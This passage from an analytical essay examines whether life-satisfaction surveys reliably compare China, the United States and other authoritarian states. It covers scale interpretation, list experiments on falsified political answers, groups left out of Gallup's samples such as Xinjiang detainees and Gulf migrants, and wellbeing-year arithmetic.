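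The size of this effect on the ladder is unknown. Most of the research on moderate answering concerns sets of questions with a few verbal options, such as "strongly agree", and *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) cautions that its models do not apply directly to a single question with a numerical scale.

People may also have different ideas of the best and worst possible life. A Chinese pensioner who remembers going hungry might put hunger at step 0, and so place an ordinary life today far above it. An American who has never gone hungry might put divorce and unemployment at step 0, and give the same life a lower number. This would make Chinese scores too high relative to American ones. Samuelsson and colleagues found that people disagree about the ends of the scale even within Britain. For 42 per cent of respondents, 10 meant the most satisfied they personally could become,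 while for 34 per cent it meant the most satisfied any human could be.

Researchers try to make different groups' ratings comparable by using vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented people. Respondents might read about a woman who earns enough to feed her family, has back pain and sees her friends once a week, and then rate how satisfied she is. If Chinese respondents put her at 5 and Americans put her at 6, the researchers conclude that Chinese respondents use lower numbers, and adjust for it. The method works only if everyone pictures the same life. A reader in a country with little public health care may assume that back pain will make the woman lose her job, and rate her lower because her life really would be worse there. According to Samuelsson and colleagues, vignette studies generally find that people use scales differently, but usually not by enough to turn a positive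 effect negative. Other researchers have questioned whether the method is valid.

An alternative is to ask people to rate something that has a correct answer. Samuelsson and colleagues, for instance, asked respondents to rate their own height from 0 to 10 and then state it in centimetres. Comparing the two answers shows how a person turns quantities into ratings, but they may not rate satisfaction the same way.

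Comparisons of whole surveys are less reassuring. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* compares countries' ranks across Gallup's poll, the World Values Survey and the newer Global Flourishing Study. On a measure of agreement where 1 means identical rankings, the Gallup and Flourishing Study ladders score 0.80, but the World Values Survey and the Flourishing Study score only 0.56 for life satisfaction. Egypt ranks near the top of the Flourishing Study's 22 countries for satisfaction and near the bottom on its ladder, although the same people answered both questions.

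Translation can't be the main reason, since different surveys produce different rankings even with the same question. No one has found a single bias large enough to overturn the global rankings. The 5.4-point gap between the Emirates and Afghanistan is surely real, but the 0.74-point gap between the United States and China is small enough that a different survey could produce a considerably different result.

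### Can anyone rank the averages at all?

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raised a more basic doubt in 2019. A person who answers 7 is presumably better off than if they had answered 6, but we don't know by how much. The step from 3 to 4 might be a bigger or smaller improvement than the step from 6 to 7. If we know only the order of the answers, we may not be able to say which of two groups is better off on average.

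Which of two countries has the higher average wellbeing can depend on how far apart the steps on the life satisfaction scale are. Suppose half the people in one country are at 3 and half at 9, while in another country half are at 6 and half at 7. The second country has the higher average score, 6.5 against 6. But if the higher steps are further apart, so that true wellbeing rises with the square of the score, the first country has the higher average wellbeing, 45 against 42.5, although the order of individuals is the same. Fabian and colleagues (2024) note that different assumptions about the steps can reverse results in many studies of life satisfaction, though not in all.

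In reply, Kaiser and Vendrik argued in 2021 that the steps would have to be very unequal to produce such reversals, and that this is improbable. The pilot by Samuelsson and colleagues gives them some tentative support. In it, 56 per cent of respondents reported using equal steps, and ratings of things like the width of an angle rose roughly in line with the true values, except near the ends of the scale. The Unjournal's *Linear WELLBYs for Comparing Interventions* (2026), an AI-assisted briefing for a workshop, describes two more kinds of evidence. Kaiser and Oswald found that a single numerical rating predicts whether people later move house, leave a partner or quit a job, and that the relationship is close to a straight line. Liu and Netzer used response times, on the theory that someone who answers 7 quickly is probably not torn between 7 and 8. They had to reject the usual assumptions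 in some cases but found broad support for them.

The Unjournal's briefing also explains why the problem is less serious for experiments. Random assignment should produce groups that use the scale in similar ways on average. People are not randomly assigned to live in China or the United States, so differences in how they use the scale can bias a comparison of national averages.

Part of the argument from life satisfaction holds even if Bond and Lang are right. The share of people above the neutral point depends only on the order of the scores, because stretching some steps of the scale and shrinking others leaves everyone on the same side of that point. With the full spread of answers and a neutral point, someone who fully accepts the criticism could still conclude that most people in China have lives worth living, but could not say how much better American lives are on average.

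### An average Chinese life and an average American one

If these problems are small and the value of a life rises by the same amount with each point above neutral, a year of the average Chinese life is worth (6.074 − N) ÷ (6.816 − N) times as much as a year of the average American life, where N is the neutral point. The table shows the result for several neutral points.

| Neutral point | Chinese average above it | American average above it | Chinese life as a share of American life |
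|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.07 | 6.82 | 89% |
| 1 | 5.07 | 5.82 | 87% |
| 2 | 4.07 | 4.82 | 85% |
| 5 | 1.07 | 1.82 | 59% |
| 6.05 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 3% |

The share of lives that count as worth living stays between 85 and 89 per cent for any neutral point of 2 or less, so the exact choice within that range matters little. The share falls quickly once the neutral point passes 5, and small errors in the scores matter more there. The invented correction for moderate answering would raise the Chinese share from 85 to 90 per cent with a neutral point of 2, but from 59 to 74 per cent with a neutral point of 5.

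The percentages also depend on the assumption that value rises evenly with the score. If the neutral point is 2 and value rises with the square root of the distance above it, so that the first few points count most, a life at the Chinese average is worth 92 per cent of one at the American average. If value rises with the square of that distance, so that the last few points count most, the figure is 72 per cent.

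The sum also uses the same neutral point for both countries. Dupret and Plant suggest that if wellbeing is satisfaction with one's life, individuals may be entitled to decide for themselves where neutral lies. If Chinese people put it at 1 and Americans at 3, the average Chinese life would be 5.07 points above neutral and the average American life 3.82, reversing the comparison. Nobody has published separate figures for the two countries that would rule this out.

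The most serious problem with the even-rise assumption is that it understates how bad terrible lives are. With a neutral point of 2, the lowest possible score is only 2 points below neutral, while the average Chinese life is 4.07 points above it. One average life would therefore outweigh two lives scored 0. But someone whom the police torture for years can't answer lower than 0, which is also the score for someone whose life is merely the worst they can picture. The UK government acknowledges in its paper that valuing every point equally gives no extra weight to people who start with low wellbeing. Anyone who would refuse to live one life of torture in exchange for any number of ordinary years can't accept these percentages as a measure of how good a country is to live in, even if every score is accurate.

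## Do people in authoritarian states answer honestly?

The comparisons so far rely on people answering honestly. But a woman in Shanghai who privately rates her life at 4 might tell an interviewer 7, because she doesn't know who will see her answer. If enough people did this, the average Chinese life could be below the neutral point despite a reported average of 6.07.

The economist Timur Kuran used the idea of preference falsification, which means voicing a false view because the true one could get you into trouble, to explain why communist governments in Eastern Europe fell so suddenly in 1989. In Kuran's account, people have a private opinion of their government and a public one, and can choose only the public one. When most opponents keep quiet, each of them thinks that few others agree. A hated government can therefore look secure until some people protest openly and the rest see how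 many others share their view.

People in democracies mislead interviewers too, for instance by claiming to have voted when they didn't, but mostly to avoid embarrassment. People under authoritarian rule may also fear losing a job or attracting police attention if they answer honestly. A promise of anonymity may not reassure them, since they can't check whether the researchers will keep it.

### How a list experiment works

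A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without any of them stating it individually. Suppose researchers want to know how many people support their country's president. They divide 1,000 respondents at random into two groups of 500. The first group reads four harmless statements, such as "I like spicy food" and "I would rather live by the sea than in the mountains". Each person says how many of the statements they agree with, but not which ones. The second group does the same with those four statements plus a fifth, "I support the president".

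Suppose the first group agrees with 2.10 statements on average and the second with 2.75. Because the researchers formed the groups at random, both should agree with about the same number of harmless statements. The difference of 0.65 must then come from the fifth statement, which means that about 65 per cent of people support the president. If 92 per cent say they do when asked directly, the researchers conclude that 27 per cent overstate their support.

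Someone in the second group who answers "three" has not revealed whether they support the president, but someone who answers "none" has admitted that they don't. Researchers therefore choose a set of harmless statements that few people would reject entirely. Statements that nobody could check also work better, because a respondent who worries about surveillance may not feel protected by "I go to a football match every week", which an official could verify.

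The method is much less precise than a direct question. If people's counts have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate of 65 per cent has a margin of error of about 12 points. A direct question to the same 1,000 people would have a margin of less than 2 points.

### Support for the government in China

List experiments in China consistently find that people overstate their support for the government, but estimates of how many do so vary widely. Wenfang Tang added one to the World Values Survey of 2012–13, which interviewed a nationally representative sample in person, and found a gap of only 4 points between the direct question and the list. Two later studies with online samples found gaps of 28 points for trust in national leaders (Li, Shi and Zhu) and 25 points for confidence in the central government (Robinson and Tannenberg). *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (2018), an earlier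 version of Robinson and Tannenberg's study, put the gap at 16 to 22 points and found it largest among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents.

In *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang (2022) surveyed 1,602 internet users in the spring of 2018, just after China had abolished its presidential term limit, allowing Xi Jinping to stay in office indefinitely. They gave people a list and asked how many of those on it they trusted. The list included their neighbours, their schoolmates or colleagues, drug users and the police, and some versions added the central or the local government. Another list concerned the term limit.

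Researchers ran two more online surveys in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 people selected to match the census by age, gender, income and province. More than 90 per cent supported the Communist Party's rule on most of the direct questions, but only 50 to 70 per cent did in the list experiments. The lists also suggested that fear of repression kept nearly 40 per cent from protesting, although only 8 per cent of those who said they would not protest gave fear as their reason.

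The largest of these experiments concerns trust in county and district officials. *The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026) analysed in-person interviews with 12,156 people from 2015. It compared the result with a separate 2014 survey in which people rated their trust in the same officials from 0 to 10. The paper counted a rating of 6 or more as trust.

| Subject | Survey | Direct question | List experiment | Gap (points) |
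|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in central government | Tang, 2012–13, in person | 92% | 88% | 4 |
| Trust in county officials | Li and colleagues, 2014 and 2015, in person | 37.8% | 23.4% | 14.4 |
| Trust in central government | Nicholson and Huang, 2018, online | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 |
| Trust in local government | Nicholson and Huang, 2018, online | 72.3% | 67.0% | 5.3 |
| Ending the term limit | Nicholson and Huang, 2018, online | 59.6% | 37.0% | 22.6 |
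| Support for Xi Jinping | 2020, online | About 95% | 65–70% | 25–30 |
| Belief that China's system is best | 2020, online | 85–89% | Just over 50% | About 35 |

Some of these gaps could be due to chance. Nicholson and Huang's list estimate for trust in the central government has a 95 per cent range from 56 to 97 per cent, which includes the 90.4 per cent who said they trusted it when asked directly. Their result on the term limit is less likely to be due to chance, because its whole range is below the direct figure.

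Differences in method probably account for much of the disagreement between Tang and the later studies. Online samples tend to be younger and better educated than the population. An interviewer's presence may also weaken the protection a list is supposed to give, since interviewers in China have seen respondents count the items on their fingers. Nicholson and Huang think people may have become more guarded between 2012 and 2018.

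People's fear of answering honestly seems to depend heavily on the subject. When a stranger asked them directly and in person, more than 60 per cent of respondents gave county officials less than 6 out of 10. Fear therefore did not keep these people from all criticism, but they appear to be much more careful about Xi Jinping and the political system as a whole.

The people with most to fear from the government may give the least reliable answers. In the 2020 surveys, ethnic minorities seemed more supportive of Xi than the Han majority when asked directly, but in the list experiments their support was about 20 points lower.

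### Reasons to doubt the larger estimates

Across 21 studies in authoritarian countries, people overstated their support for the regime by an average of 14 points, about half as much as in the 2020 Chinese surveys. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) found an even smaller gap in Russia in *Is Putin's popularity real?*. In early 2015 they asked people how many politicians on a list they supported. One list named Vladimir Zhirinovsky, Gennady Zyuganov and Sergei Mironov, and some respondents got the same list with Vladimir Putin added. Putin's estimated support was about 80 per cent using the lists and 86 to 88 per cent when interviewers asked directly, according to an account published by the scholars' network PONARS Eurasia.

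The team repeated the list experiments between late 2020 and mid-2022, and the lists put Putin's support 10 to 20 points below the polls. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Gehlbach, Frye and colleagues doubt that people had become so much less honest. They also ran placebo experiments, which add an item that nobody has a reason to lie about. A list should then give the same result as a direct question, and if the result is lower, the method is at fault. The placebo results suggested that the lists understated Putin's popularity.

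If lists have the same effect in China, the true gap there is smaller than 25 or 30 points. But list experiments can also overstate a government's support. People with little education sometimes give a higher count just because the list is longer. Respondents may also guess why a statement about Xi Jinping appears among statements about bicycles, and answer as cautiously as they would to a direct question. So 50 to 70 per cent is only a rough estimate of the party's support.

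Researchers can also look for fear by counting the people who refuse to answer. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (Shen and Truex 2020) did this with the World Values Survey. It took the share of people who said "don't know" or gave no answer to three questions about the regime, and subtracted the share who did so on three ordinary questions. The difference averaged 2.2 percentage points in authoritarian countries and 1.4 in full democracies. People in most authoritarian countries were about as willing to answer as people in democracies. China was an exception, with some of the largest differences in the 2001, 2007 and 2012 surveys. However, Chinese people born in the late 1980s and early 1990s skipped sensitive questions no more often than people in Western democracies.

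Low refusal rates are only weak evidence of honesty, because a frightened person can answer every question and lie. For example, Shen and Truex found little sign of self-censorship in Zimbabwe. But Afrobarometer (2020), a network that surveys public opinion across Africa, concluded that Zimbabweans professed to trust their president while their economy was in ruins partly because they feared seeming anti-government. Li and colleagues compared earlier Chinese studies and found that educated, well-off city dwellers seldom refuse to answer but more often give false answers. Poorer and less educated people more often refuse, perhaps because they don't know what a question about democracy or human rights means.

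### Do people also hide unhappiness?

None of these experiments tested whether people exaggerate how satisfied they are with their own lives. A question about life satisfaction doesn't mention the government, and it has no obviously loyal answer. A man with a bad back and a failing marriage can give his life a low rating without criticising anybody. But a government that takes credit for its people's prosperity may not welcome complaints, so a cautious person might reasonably decide that a high rating is safer.

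Many people under authoritarian rule are willing to report misery in surveys. Afghans under the Taliban rate their lives at 1.45 on average, which is too low to be much inflated, and Egyptians rate theirs at 3.86. In China, reported satisfaction fell during the 1990s as state enterprises laid off workers, though fear may have made the fall look smaller than it was.

A political purge in Shanghai provided the closest thing to a direct test. On 25 September 2006, Chinese state television announced that Chen Liangyu, the city's Communist Party leader, had been dismissed for corruption. Chen was popular in Shanghai, and many foreign journalists thought the real reason was a power struggle with the national leadership. Interviewers for the Chinese General Social Survey happened to be working in the city at the time, and questioned 119 people before the news and 281 after it. *Lying or Believing?*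 (Jiang and Yang, 2015) compares the two groups, using 11 other provinces to allow for changes across the country.

After the purge, people in Shanghai agreed more strongly with three statements of the kind "Following the government can never be wrong". Agreement rose by between 14 and 32 per cent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary from person to person. Over the same weeks, their reported happiness fell by 51 per cent of a standard deviation, and they became less inclined to think the courts were independent. After the purge, but not before, respondents also expressed more support for the government to older interviewers, whom they might more easily have taken for officials.

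Jiang and Yang conclude that people were hiding their disapproval. They treat happiness as one of the questions people had no reason to lie about, and they offer some evidence for this. Nobody in the Shanghai sample skipped the happiness question, while almost 10 per cent skipped the political ones. In 2013 they also surveyed 311 people online, asking some for their own answers and the rest for the answers most people would give. The two sets of answers differed on the political questions but not on happiness.

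Shanghai residents may instead have been unhappy about their pensions. The charges against Chen included misusing the city's social security fund, so some people may have sincerely supported the purge. On either explanation, people who were showing more loyalty to the government were also willing to tell interviewers that they were less happy.

The purge is weaker evidence about how happy people were to begin with. If everyone in Shanghai had overstated their happiness by the same amount before and after the news, the reported fall would be the same. The results make it unlikely that people report being happier when political pressure rises, but they can't rule out that people habitually overstate their happiness by a constant amount.

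### Who people think is asking

Fear should affect answers most when people believe the government will see what they said. Afrobarometer ends its interviews by asking people who they think sent the interviewer, and many name the government even though the interviewer has said otherwise. In Guinea in 2013, 56 per cent of those who thought the government had sent the interviewer said they trusted President Alpha Condé "a lot", compared with 31 per cent of the others. In democratic Ghana the difference was only 4 percentage points.

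*The autocratic trust bias* (Tannenberg, 2017) found the same pattern in answers from more than 140,000 people in 36 African countries. In the less democratic countries, people who suspected that the government was behind the survey expressed more trust in the president and the ruling party, and reported less corruption in the president's office. They were no more likely to say they trusted their neighbours or relatives in the two later surveys that included such questions, though an earlier, smaller survey did show a difference. *The autocratic bias* (Tannenberg, 2022), which covered more than 228,000 respondents in 37 countries, again found that the type of regime had no systematic effect on answers to apolitical questions.

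Researchers disagree about whether people answer political questions honestly. Zimbalist (2017) found that fear of the state leads people in less open African societies to rate their government more favourably. *Fear of the state in governance surveys?*, which covers eight African countries, found no systematic difference between the answers of people who thought the government was behind the survey and those of people who thought it was independent. Shen and Truex report that in China, Lei and Lu told some respondents that a survey was connected with the Communist Party, and this did not make their answers more politically correct.

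These results are encouraging but indirect, because trust in neighbours is not the same as satisfaction with life. The comparison also can't detect fear that both groups share. If people in China expect the authorities to read every survey, the name on the form will make little difference to their answers. Respondents may also exaggerate hardship in the hope of receiving aid if they think an independent organisation is asking, as Tannenberg points out.

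One result from China could suggest that exaggeration spreads from political questions to life satisfaction. Nicholson and Huang found that people who reported high life satisfaction overstated their trust in local government, while people who reported low satisfaction did not. Perhaps the same cautious people inflate both answers. Nicholson and Huang had predicted the pattern because they thought comfortable people had more to lose by offending the authorities. That explanation has some support, since people with high incomes also overstated their trust. Both explanations could be true. No one has yet run the obvious test, a list experiment with an item such as "I am satisfied with my life".

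### Surveys and social media

People also write about their lives when no interviewer is asking. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (Iacus, Porro and Qi, 2026) compares the World Values Survey with an index built from Twitter posts. Language models rated about 10 billion location-tagged posts for signs of happiness, life satisfaction, inner peace, depression and anxiety. The researchers could match posts with surveys from the same years for 30 countries.

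Countries' wellbeing online and in the survey agreed only loosely. The correlation was 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, and its margin of error includes zero. Iran and Turkey scored low online, with little happiness and much depression and anxiety, but were close to the average in the survey.

People under authoritarian rule don't generally look happier in surveys than on Twitter, as they would if falsified survey answers were the main cause of the mismatch between the two. Iranians do, but in Russia and Hong Kong, posts are more positive than survey answers would predict. The same is true in Serbia and Greece, and fear of interviewers can't explain the mismatch among Greeks, who have no reason to fear them.

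A likelier explanation is that people who post publicly with their location switched on are unusual. They tend to be younger, richer and more urban than their neighbours. The religious results from the same project fit this. Iranian and Turkish posts contained less religious expression than average, while survey respondents in both countries were more religious than average. An unusually secular and discontented group of users would produce both results. (In Iran, people might also exaggerate their faith to an interviewer, since the state is a theocracy.)

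Posts are public too, and someone who fears an interviewer has at least as much reason to fear a government that reads social media. The two sources also measure somewhat different things, since the online index covers depression and anxiety and the survey has no questions on either. Iacus and colleagues regard the sources as complementary and don't use either to check whether people were honest in the other. The gloomy posts on Iranian Twitter are a reason to examine Iran's survey scores more closely, but they don't show that the scores are false.

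### How much exaggeration would it take?

Even without a direct test, we can calculate how dishonest people would have to be for the Chinese average to mislead. If some respondents overstate their satisfaction, the reported average is too high by their share of the sample multiplied by their average overstatement. The table shows how much these respondents would have to exaggerate, on average, for the reported 6.07 to hide a true average of 5 or 2, two of the candidates for the neutral point.

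| Share who overstate | Points each, if the true average is 5 | Points each, if the true average is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 7.6 | 29.1 (impossible) |
| 30% | 3.6 | 13.6 (impossible) |
| 50% | 2.1 | 8.1 |
| 100% | 1.1 | 4.1 |

The gap in the 2020 list experiments was close to 30 per cent. If 30 per cent of people exaggerated their life satisfaction, each would have to add about 3.6 points to hide a true average of 5. Someone who felt their life was a 3 would have to answer 6 or 7. That is a large exaggeration, but a frightened person might make it. A small exaggeration by everybody would have the same effect, and the list experiments can't rule that out because they are about politics.

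If 30 per cent of people exaggerated their life satisfaction, the true average could not be as low as 2, because the scale has only ten points. Even if they were all at 0 and claimed to be at 10, the true average would be just over 3. For it to be 2, half the population would have to exaggerate by 8 points each, or everyone by 4. So if the neutral point is about 2, as most of the surveyed estimates suggest, dishonest answers could not plausibly hide a Chinese average below neutral, though they might if the neutral point is 5.

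Comparisons between countries are more sensitive to dishonest answers. If 30 per cent of Chinese respondents overstated their life satisfaction by one point and Americans answered honestly, the true Chinese average would be 5.77. The gap with the United States would grow from 0.74 to 1.04 points. With a neutral point of 2, the average Chinese life would then be worth 78 per cent of the average American one, instead of 85 per cent.

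Falsification could also hide many bad lives without changing the conclusion about the average life. Suppose that 30 per cent of people in China were really at 1 but told interviewers 6. The true average would be 4.57, still far above a neutral point of 2, but about 420 million people would be below neutral. The list experiments are not evidence of falsification this extreme, because a person can dislike Xi Jinping and still enjoy life. But if those who hide their political views are often people the government has treated badly, their answers about their own lives most need checking.

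## Whose lives do the surveys leave out?

Even if everyone answers honestly, an average describes only the people researchers can reach. Gallup aims to interview civilians aged 15 and over who don't live in institutions. According to Gallup's *Worldwide Research Methodology and Codebook* (2026), face-to-face interviewers visit only households with their own cooking facilities, even if that means a small fire in a courtyard, and skip dormitories, rooming houses and barracks. Prisoners, detainees, conscripts in barracks and children under 15 therefore have no chance of taking part.

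These rules apply in every country, and they don't always make authoritarian states look better. The United States imprisons about 0.5 per cent of its population, several times the share that China officially reports. But China's official count omits some forms of detention, and China detains some people for their religion or opinions. The rule about dormitories matters more in China than in most countries, because tens of millions of migrant workers there have lived in housing provided by their factory or building site.

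### Excluded groups and regions

Gallup publishes the exclusions for each country, and some of the early ones were large. In 2005–06, according to its *Country Data Set Details*, Gallup interviewed only Saudis and other Arabs in Saudi Arabia, which left out nearly half of the adults there. The same rule excluded about a fifth of adults in Kuwait. In Cuba, Gallup covered only Havana and Santiago, which contain about a third of the population.

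Coverage of the Gulf has improved a great deal. Gallup now telephones people there and accepts anyone who can complete the interview in one of several languages. In 2025 these were Arabic, English and Hindi, plus Urdu in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, Bengali in Kuwait, and both Urdu and Bengali in Oman, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026). The foundation, a British safety charity, pays for a set of questions in Gallup's poll. Leaving out Bengali in Saudi Arabia is a serious gap, since more than two million Bangladeshis live there. Gallup could now reach a labourer in a company dormitory by mobile phone, but not a maid whose employer has taken her phone.

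The surveys also leave out some questions. In the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, interviewers did not ask whether people had experienced discrimination because of their skin colour, religion, nationality or ethnic group, gender or disability. In Saudi Arabia they also did not ask how much the government cares about people's wellbeing. A Nepali builder in Dubai could rate his life a 4, but the survey would not show whether discrimination was part of the reason.

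In Central Asia, Gallup has lost access to regions soon after governments used force there. Its 2021 survey of Uzbekistan lists no exclusions. In early July 2022, security forces put down protests in Karakalpakstan over a government plan to weaken the region's autonomy, and at least 21 people died. Gallup began that year's survey on 6 July without the region, which has 6 per cent of the country's population, and still excluded it in 2025. In Tajikistan, the security service closed Gorno-Badakhshan, where about 3 per cent of the population lives, to all surveys in 2023, a year after a deadly crackdown on the region's Pamiri minority.

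Surveys can also miss people under foreign occupation. The 2025 Ukrainian sample excluded about 12 per cent of the population, who live in Russian-controlled areas that Ukrainian mobile networks don't reach. Their answers would be especially useful for studying how conquest by an authoritarian state affects wellbeing.

Lloyd's Register Foundation's 2025 list of 140 countries and territories omits several of the harshest states: North Korea, Eritrea, Turkmenistan, Belarus, Syria and Cuba. Gallup has surveyed some of these in other years, but some countries legally require it to get government permission, so the most closed regimes are the least likely to appear. The published scores therefore come from a somewhat favourable selection of authoritarian states.

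### Xinjiang and Tibet

Xinjiang, in China's north-west, is home to most of the country's Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people. Gallup left out Xinjiang and Tibet in 2019 and put their combined share of the population at less than 5 per cent. Their share in China's 2020 census was about 2.1 per cent, or nearly 30 million people. Since 2020 Gallup has listed only Tibet as excluded, except in 2023, when it listed no exclusions.

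Uyghurs may therefore be in the recent samples, but there can't be many. They make up about 0.8 per cent of China's population, so a proportional sample of 3,010 people would include about 25. Gallup offers the questionnaire only in Chinese, which some older and rural Uyghurs read poorly or not at all.

Chinese universities' surveys have similar gaps. The Chinese General Social Survey, which Jiang and Yang used to study the Shanghai purge, covered every province in 2010. Pew Research Center's *Appendix C* (2023) shows that from 2013 to 2018 the survey omitted Xinjiang, Tibet and the island of Hainan, though it covered 97 per cent of adults. The 2021 survey omitted 12 provinces, including Guangdong and Shanghai, and covered only 70 per cent of adults. In 2012 another large study, the China Family Panel Studies, left out Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia, Ningxia and Qinghai, which all have large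 ethnic minorities.

### How Gallup's method in China changed

Gallup has also changed how it reaches people in China. The table shows its two earliest surveys there and all those it lists from 2019 onwards.

| Fieldwork | Method | Interviews | Regions excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Face to face | 3,730 | None listed |
| 2007 | Face to face and landline | 4,238 | None listed |
| 2019 | Face to face | 3,709 | Xinjiang and Tibet |
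| 2020 | Mobile phone | 3,503 | Tibet |
| December 2021 – January 2022 | Mobile phone | 3,500 | Tibet |
| 2023 | Web form | 2,221 | None listed |
| 2025 | Web form | 3,010 | Tibet |

Gallup lists no Chinese survey for 2022 or 2024 in its January 2025 edition. Unless it later added one for 2024, China's average of 6.07 for 2023–2025 comes entirely from the two web surveys.

China was the only one of the 140 countries and territories Gallup surveyed in 2025 where people filled in a web form by themselves. Elsewhere Gallup picks households or telephone numbers at random, but in China it drew on commercial panels of people who had signed up to take surveys, and set quotas for age, gender, region and education. It gave more weight to the kinds of people who were scarce in the panels. As Lloyd's Register Foundation cautions, the usual margins of error don't apply to a sample like this, because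 nobody knows how likely any given person was to be included.

Weighting can correct for some but not all differences between panel members and everyone else. Roughly a fifth of people in China don't use the internet, and many of them are old or live in the countryside. Gallup can count a 70-year-old villager on the panel several times to stand in for villagers who are offline. If the offline villagers are lonelier or poorer than the one who fills in surveys on a smartphone, the Chinese average will be too high.

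Online surveys could make answers more or less honest. There is no interviewer to impress or fear, and people generally describe their lives slightly more positively to a live interviewer than online. But Chinese internet accounts are linked to real identities, so a cautious person may assume that the authorities can trace an online answer. Gallup warns that people under some authoritarian governments may not be fully forthcoming, which could inflate scores.

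One of Gallup's quality checks may also remove some frightened people from the sample. It screens out web respondents who choose "don't know" too often, since they may be clicking through without reading. But people also skip questions out of fear, and poor and less educated people in China skip political ones especially often. The check could therefore leave a sample that is slightly more satisfied than the population.

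Gallup collected China's early scores mostly on doorsteps and the latest ones online, which makes the rise from below 5 to above 6 harder to interpret. A web panel can include factory workers living in dormitories, whom a doorstep survey could not reach. In 2023 Gallup used both telephone and web surveys in 26 other countries, so the two methods can be compared there, but in China it used only the web. The rise began well before the switch, so the new method can't explain all of it, but it could have raised or lowered the latest scores by a few tenths of a point.

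### What is known about the missing

No one has put the ladder question to a representative sample of Uyghur detainees or North Koreans. Outsiders know about their lives mainly from people who left, along with leaked documents and satellite images.

Researchers commonly estimate that China held a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps in Xinjiang at the peak in the late 2010s. The United Nations human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions were arbitrary and might amount to crimes against humanity. It also found allegations of torture and sexual violence in the camps credible. The Chinese government describes the camps as vocational training centres and says that everyone in them had graduated by the end of 2019, but courts have also given many Uyghurs long prison sentences. Former detainees describe crowded cells, beatings and months of political indoctrination.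 Probably few people would rate such a life above 2, though the detainees who escaped abroad may not have had typical experiences.

Migrant workers in the Gulf are a more mixed case. Sponsorship rules have tied their right to stay to a particular employer, though several governments have loosened them. Human rights groups have documented confiscated passports, unpaid wages, heavy recruitment debts and deaths from heat. Yet many migrants earn several times what they could at home, and some return to the Gulf for a second or third contract. Their lives may well be worth living and still be much worse than one would infer from the Saudi or Emirati average.

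North Korea has about 26 million people, and everything known about their wellbeing suggests it is very low. In 2014, a United Nations inquiry estimated that the state held between 80,000 and 120,000 political prisoners, and it described deliberate starvation, torture and forced labour in the camps. Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland surveyed more than 1,300 North Korean refugees in China in 2004–05 and another 300 in South Korea in 2008. Many had gone hungry or lost relatives in the famine of the 1990s, and many showed signs of severe psychological distress.

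Refugees are not typical North Koreans. Most are women from the poor provinces along the Chinese border, and people content with their lives have less reason to risk escape. Flight and resettlement can themselves cause distress. An official's family in Pyongyang probably lives much better than these refugees did. But people in the prison camps almost certainly live worse, and very few of them get out and can be surveyed.

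### How much the missing could change the average

If a share *s* of China's population is missing from the surveys and would rate their lives at 1, the true average is 6.07 × (1 − *s*) + 1 × *s*. The table applies this formula to groups of different sizes, using a population of 1.4 billion.

| Missing people who rate life at 1 | Share of population | True average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.07% | 6.07 |
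| 30 million | 2.1% | 5.96 |
| 42 million | 3% | 5.92 |
| 140 million | 10% | 5.56 |
| 294 million | 21% | 5.01 |
| 1.1 billion | 80% | 2.01 |

The first row uses a common estimate of the number of people in the Xinjiang camps, and the second covers everyone in Xinjiang and Tibet. The second row is far too pessimistic, since about two in five people in Xinjiang are Han Chinese and most Uyghurs were never in a camp, but it still lowers the average by only a tenth of a point. Adding a missing 3 per cent, about as many people as live in Canada, lowers the average to 5.92. It would take nearly 300 million missing people with a score of 1 to lower it to 5, and more than a billion to lower it to 2.

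So the people whom the surveys miss can't plausibly pull the average Chinese life below a neutral point of about 2. This supports the argument from life satisfaction as far as the average is concerned. But the same arithmetic makes an average almost useless for detecting concentrated persecution. If a government locked up and tortured a million people, the country's average score would fall by less than a hundredth of a point, and a slightly better harvest could completely hide the drop.

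Including North Korea would make little difference either. If all 26 million North Koreans rated their lives at 2, adding them to the Chinese figures would lower the average from 6.07 to 6.00.

The people surveys miss matter much more to the average in the Gulf, where they could be a large part of the population. If Gallup still fails to reach a fifth of adults in Saudi Arabia, and those adults would rate their lives at 4, including them would lower the Saudi average from 6.82 to 6.26. That would put the country just below Uzbekistan instead of level with the United States.

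Learning how a regime treats the people it persecutes requires evidence beyond surveys, such as the number of political prisoners and what happens to them. That number also matters for predictions. Persecution of 3 per cent of the population barely affects average life satisfaction today, but the argument about the future depends on whether a state with advanced AI would persecute fewer people or many more.

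### The dead

Surveys can interview only survivors, so they leave out the people a government has killed. Between 1959 and 1961, a famine caused largely by Mao Zedong's policies killed tens of millions of people in China. Soviet records show about 680,000 executions in the purge of 1937–38, or 0.4 per cent of the population.

Killing unhappy people raises the average. China would score 5.92 if Gallup could survey the 42 million people the table places at 1, and 6.07 if the government killed them all.

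Counting wellbeing-years (WELLBYs) instead of averaging scores avoids this absurd result, because each death then counts as the loss of all the good years the person would have had. Suppose the famine killed 30 million people, and each lost 30 years at 2 points above neutral. The loss would be 1.8 billion WELLBYs, equivalent to everyone in China at the time, about 660 million people, being a full point less satisfied for nearly three years. The scores are invented, and the total excludes the hunger and the grief of the survivors.

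Present-day China does well on this measure. Its life expectancy is about 79 years, roughly the same as in the United States, so accounting for lifespan as well as satisfaction does not widen the gap between the two countries. Mass killing counts much more against the record of authoritarian states over the past century than against today's Chinese government. That longer record is at least as relevant to a forecast that covers centuries.

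## Does authoritarian rule itself make people less satisfied?

Saudis and Egyptians both live under authoritarian rule, but Saudis rate their lives almost three points higher. Saudis are also far richer on average and live longer. Income, health, culture and peace all affect a country's score, so the Chinese average doesn't show whether Communist Party rule makes people more or less satisfied than they would otherwise be.

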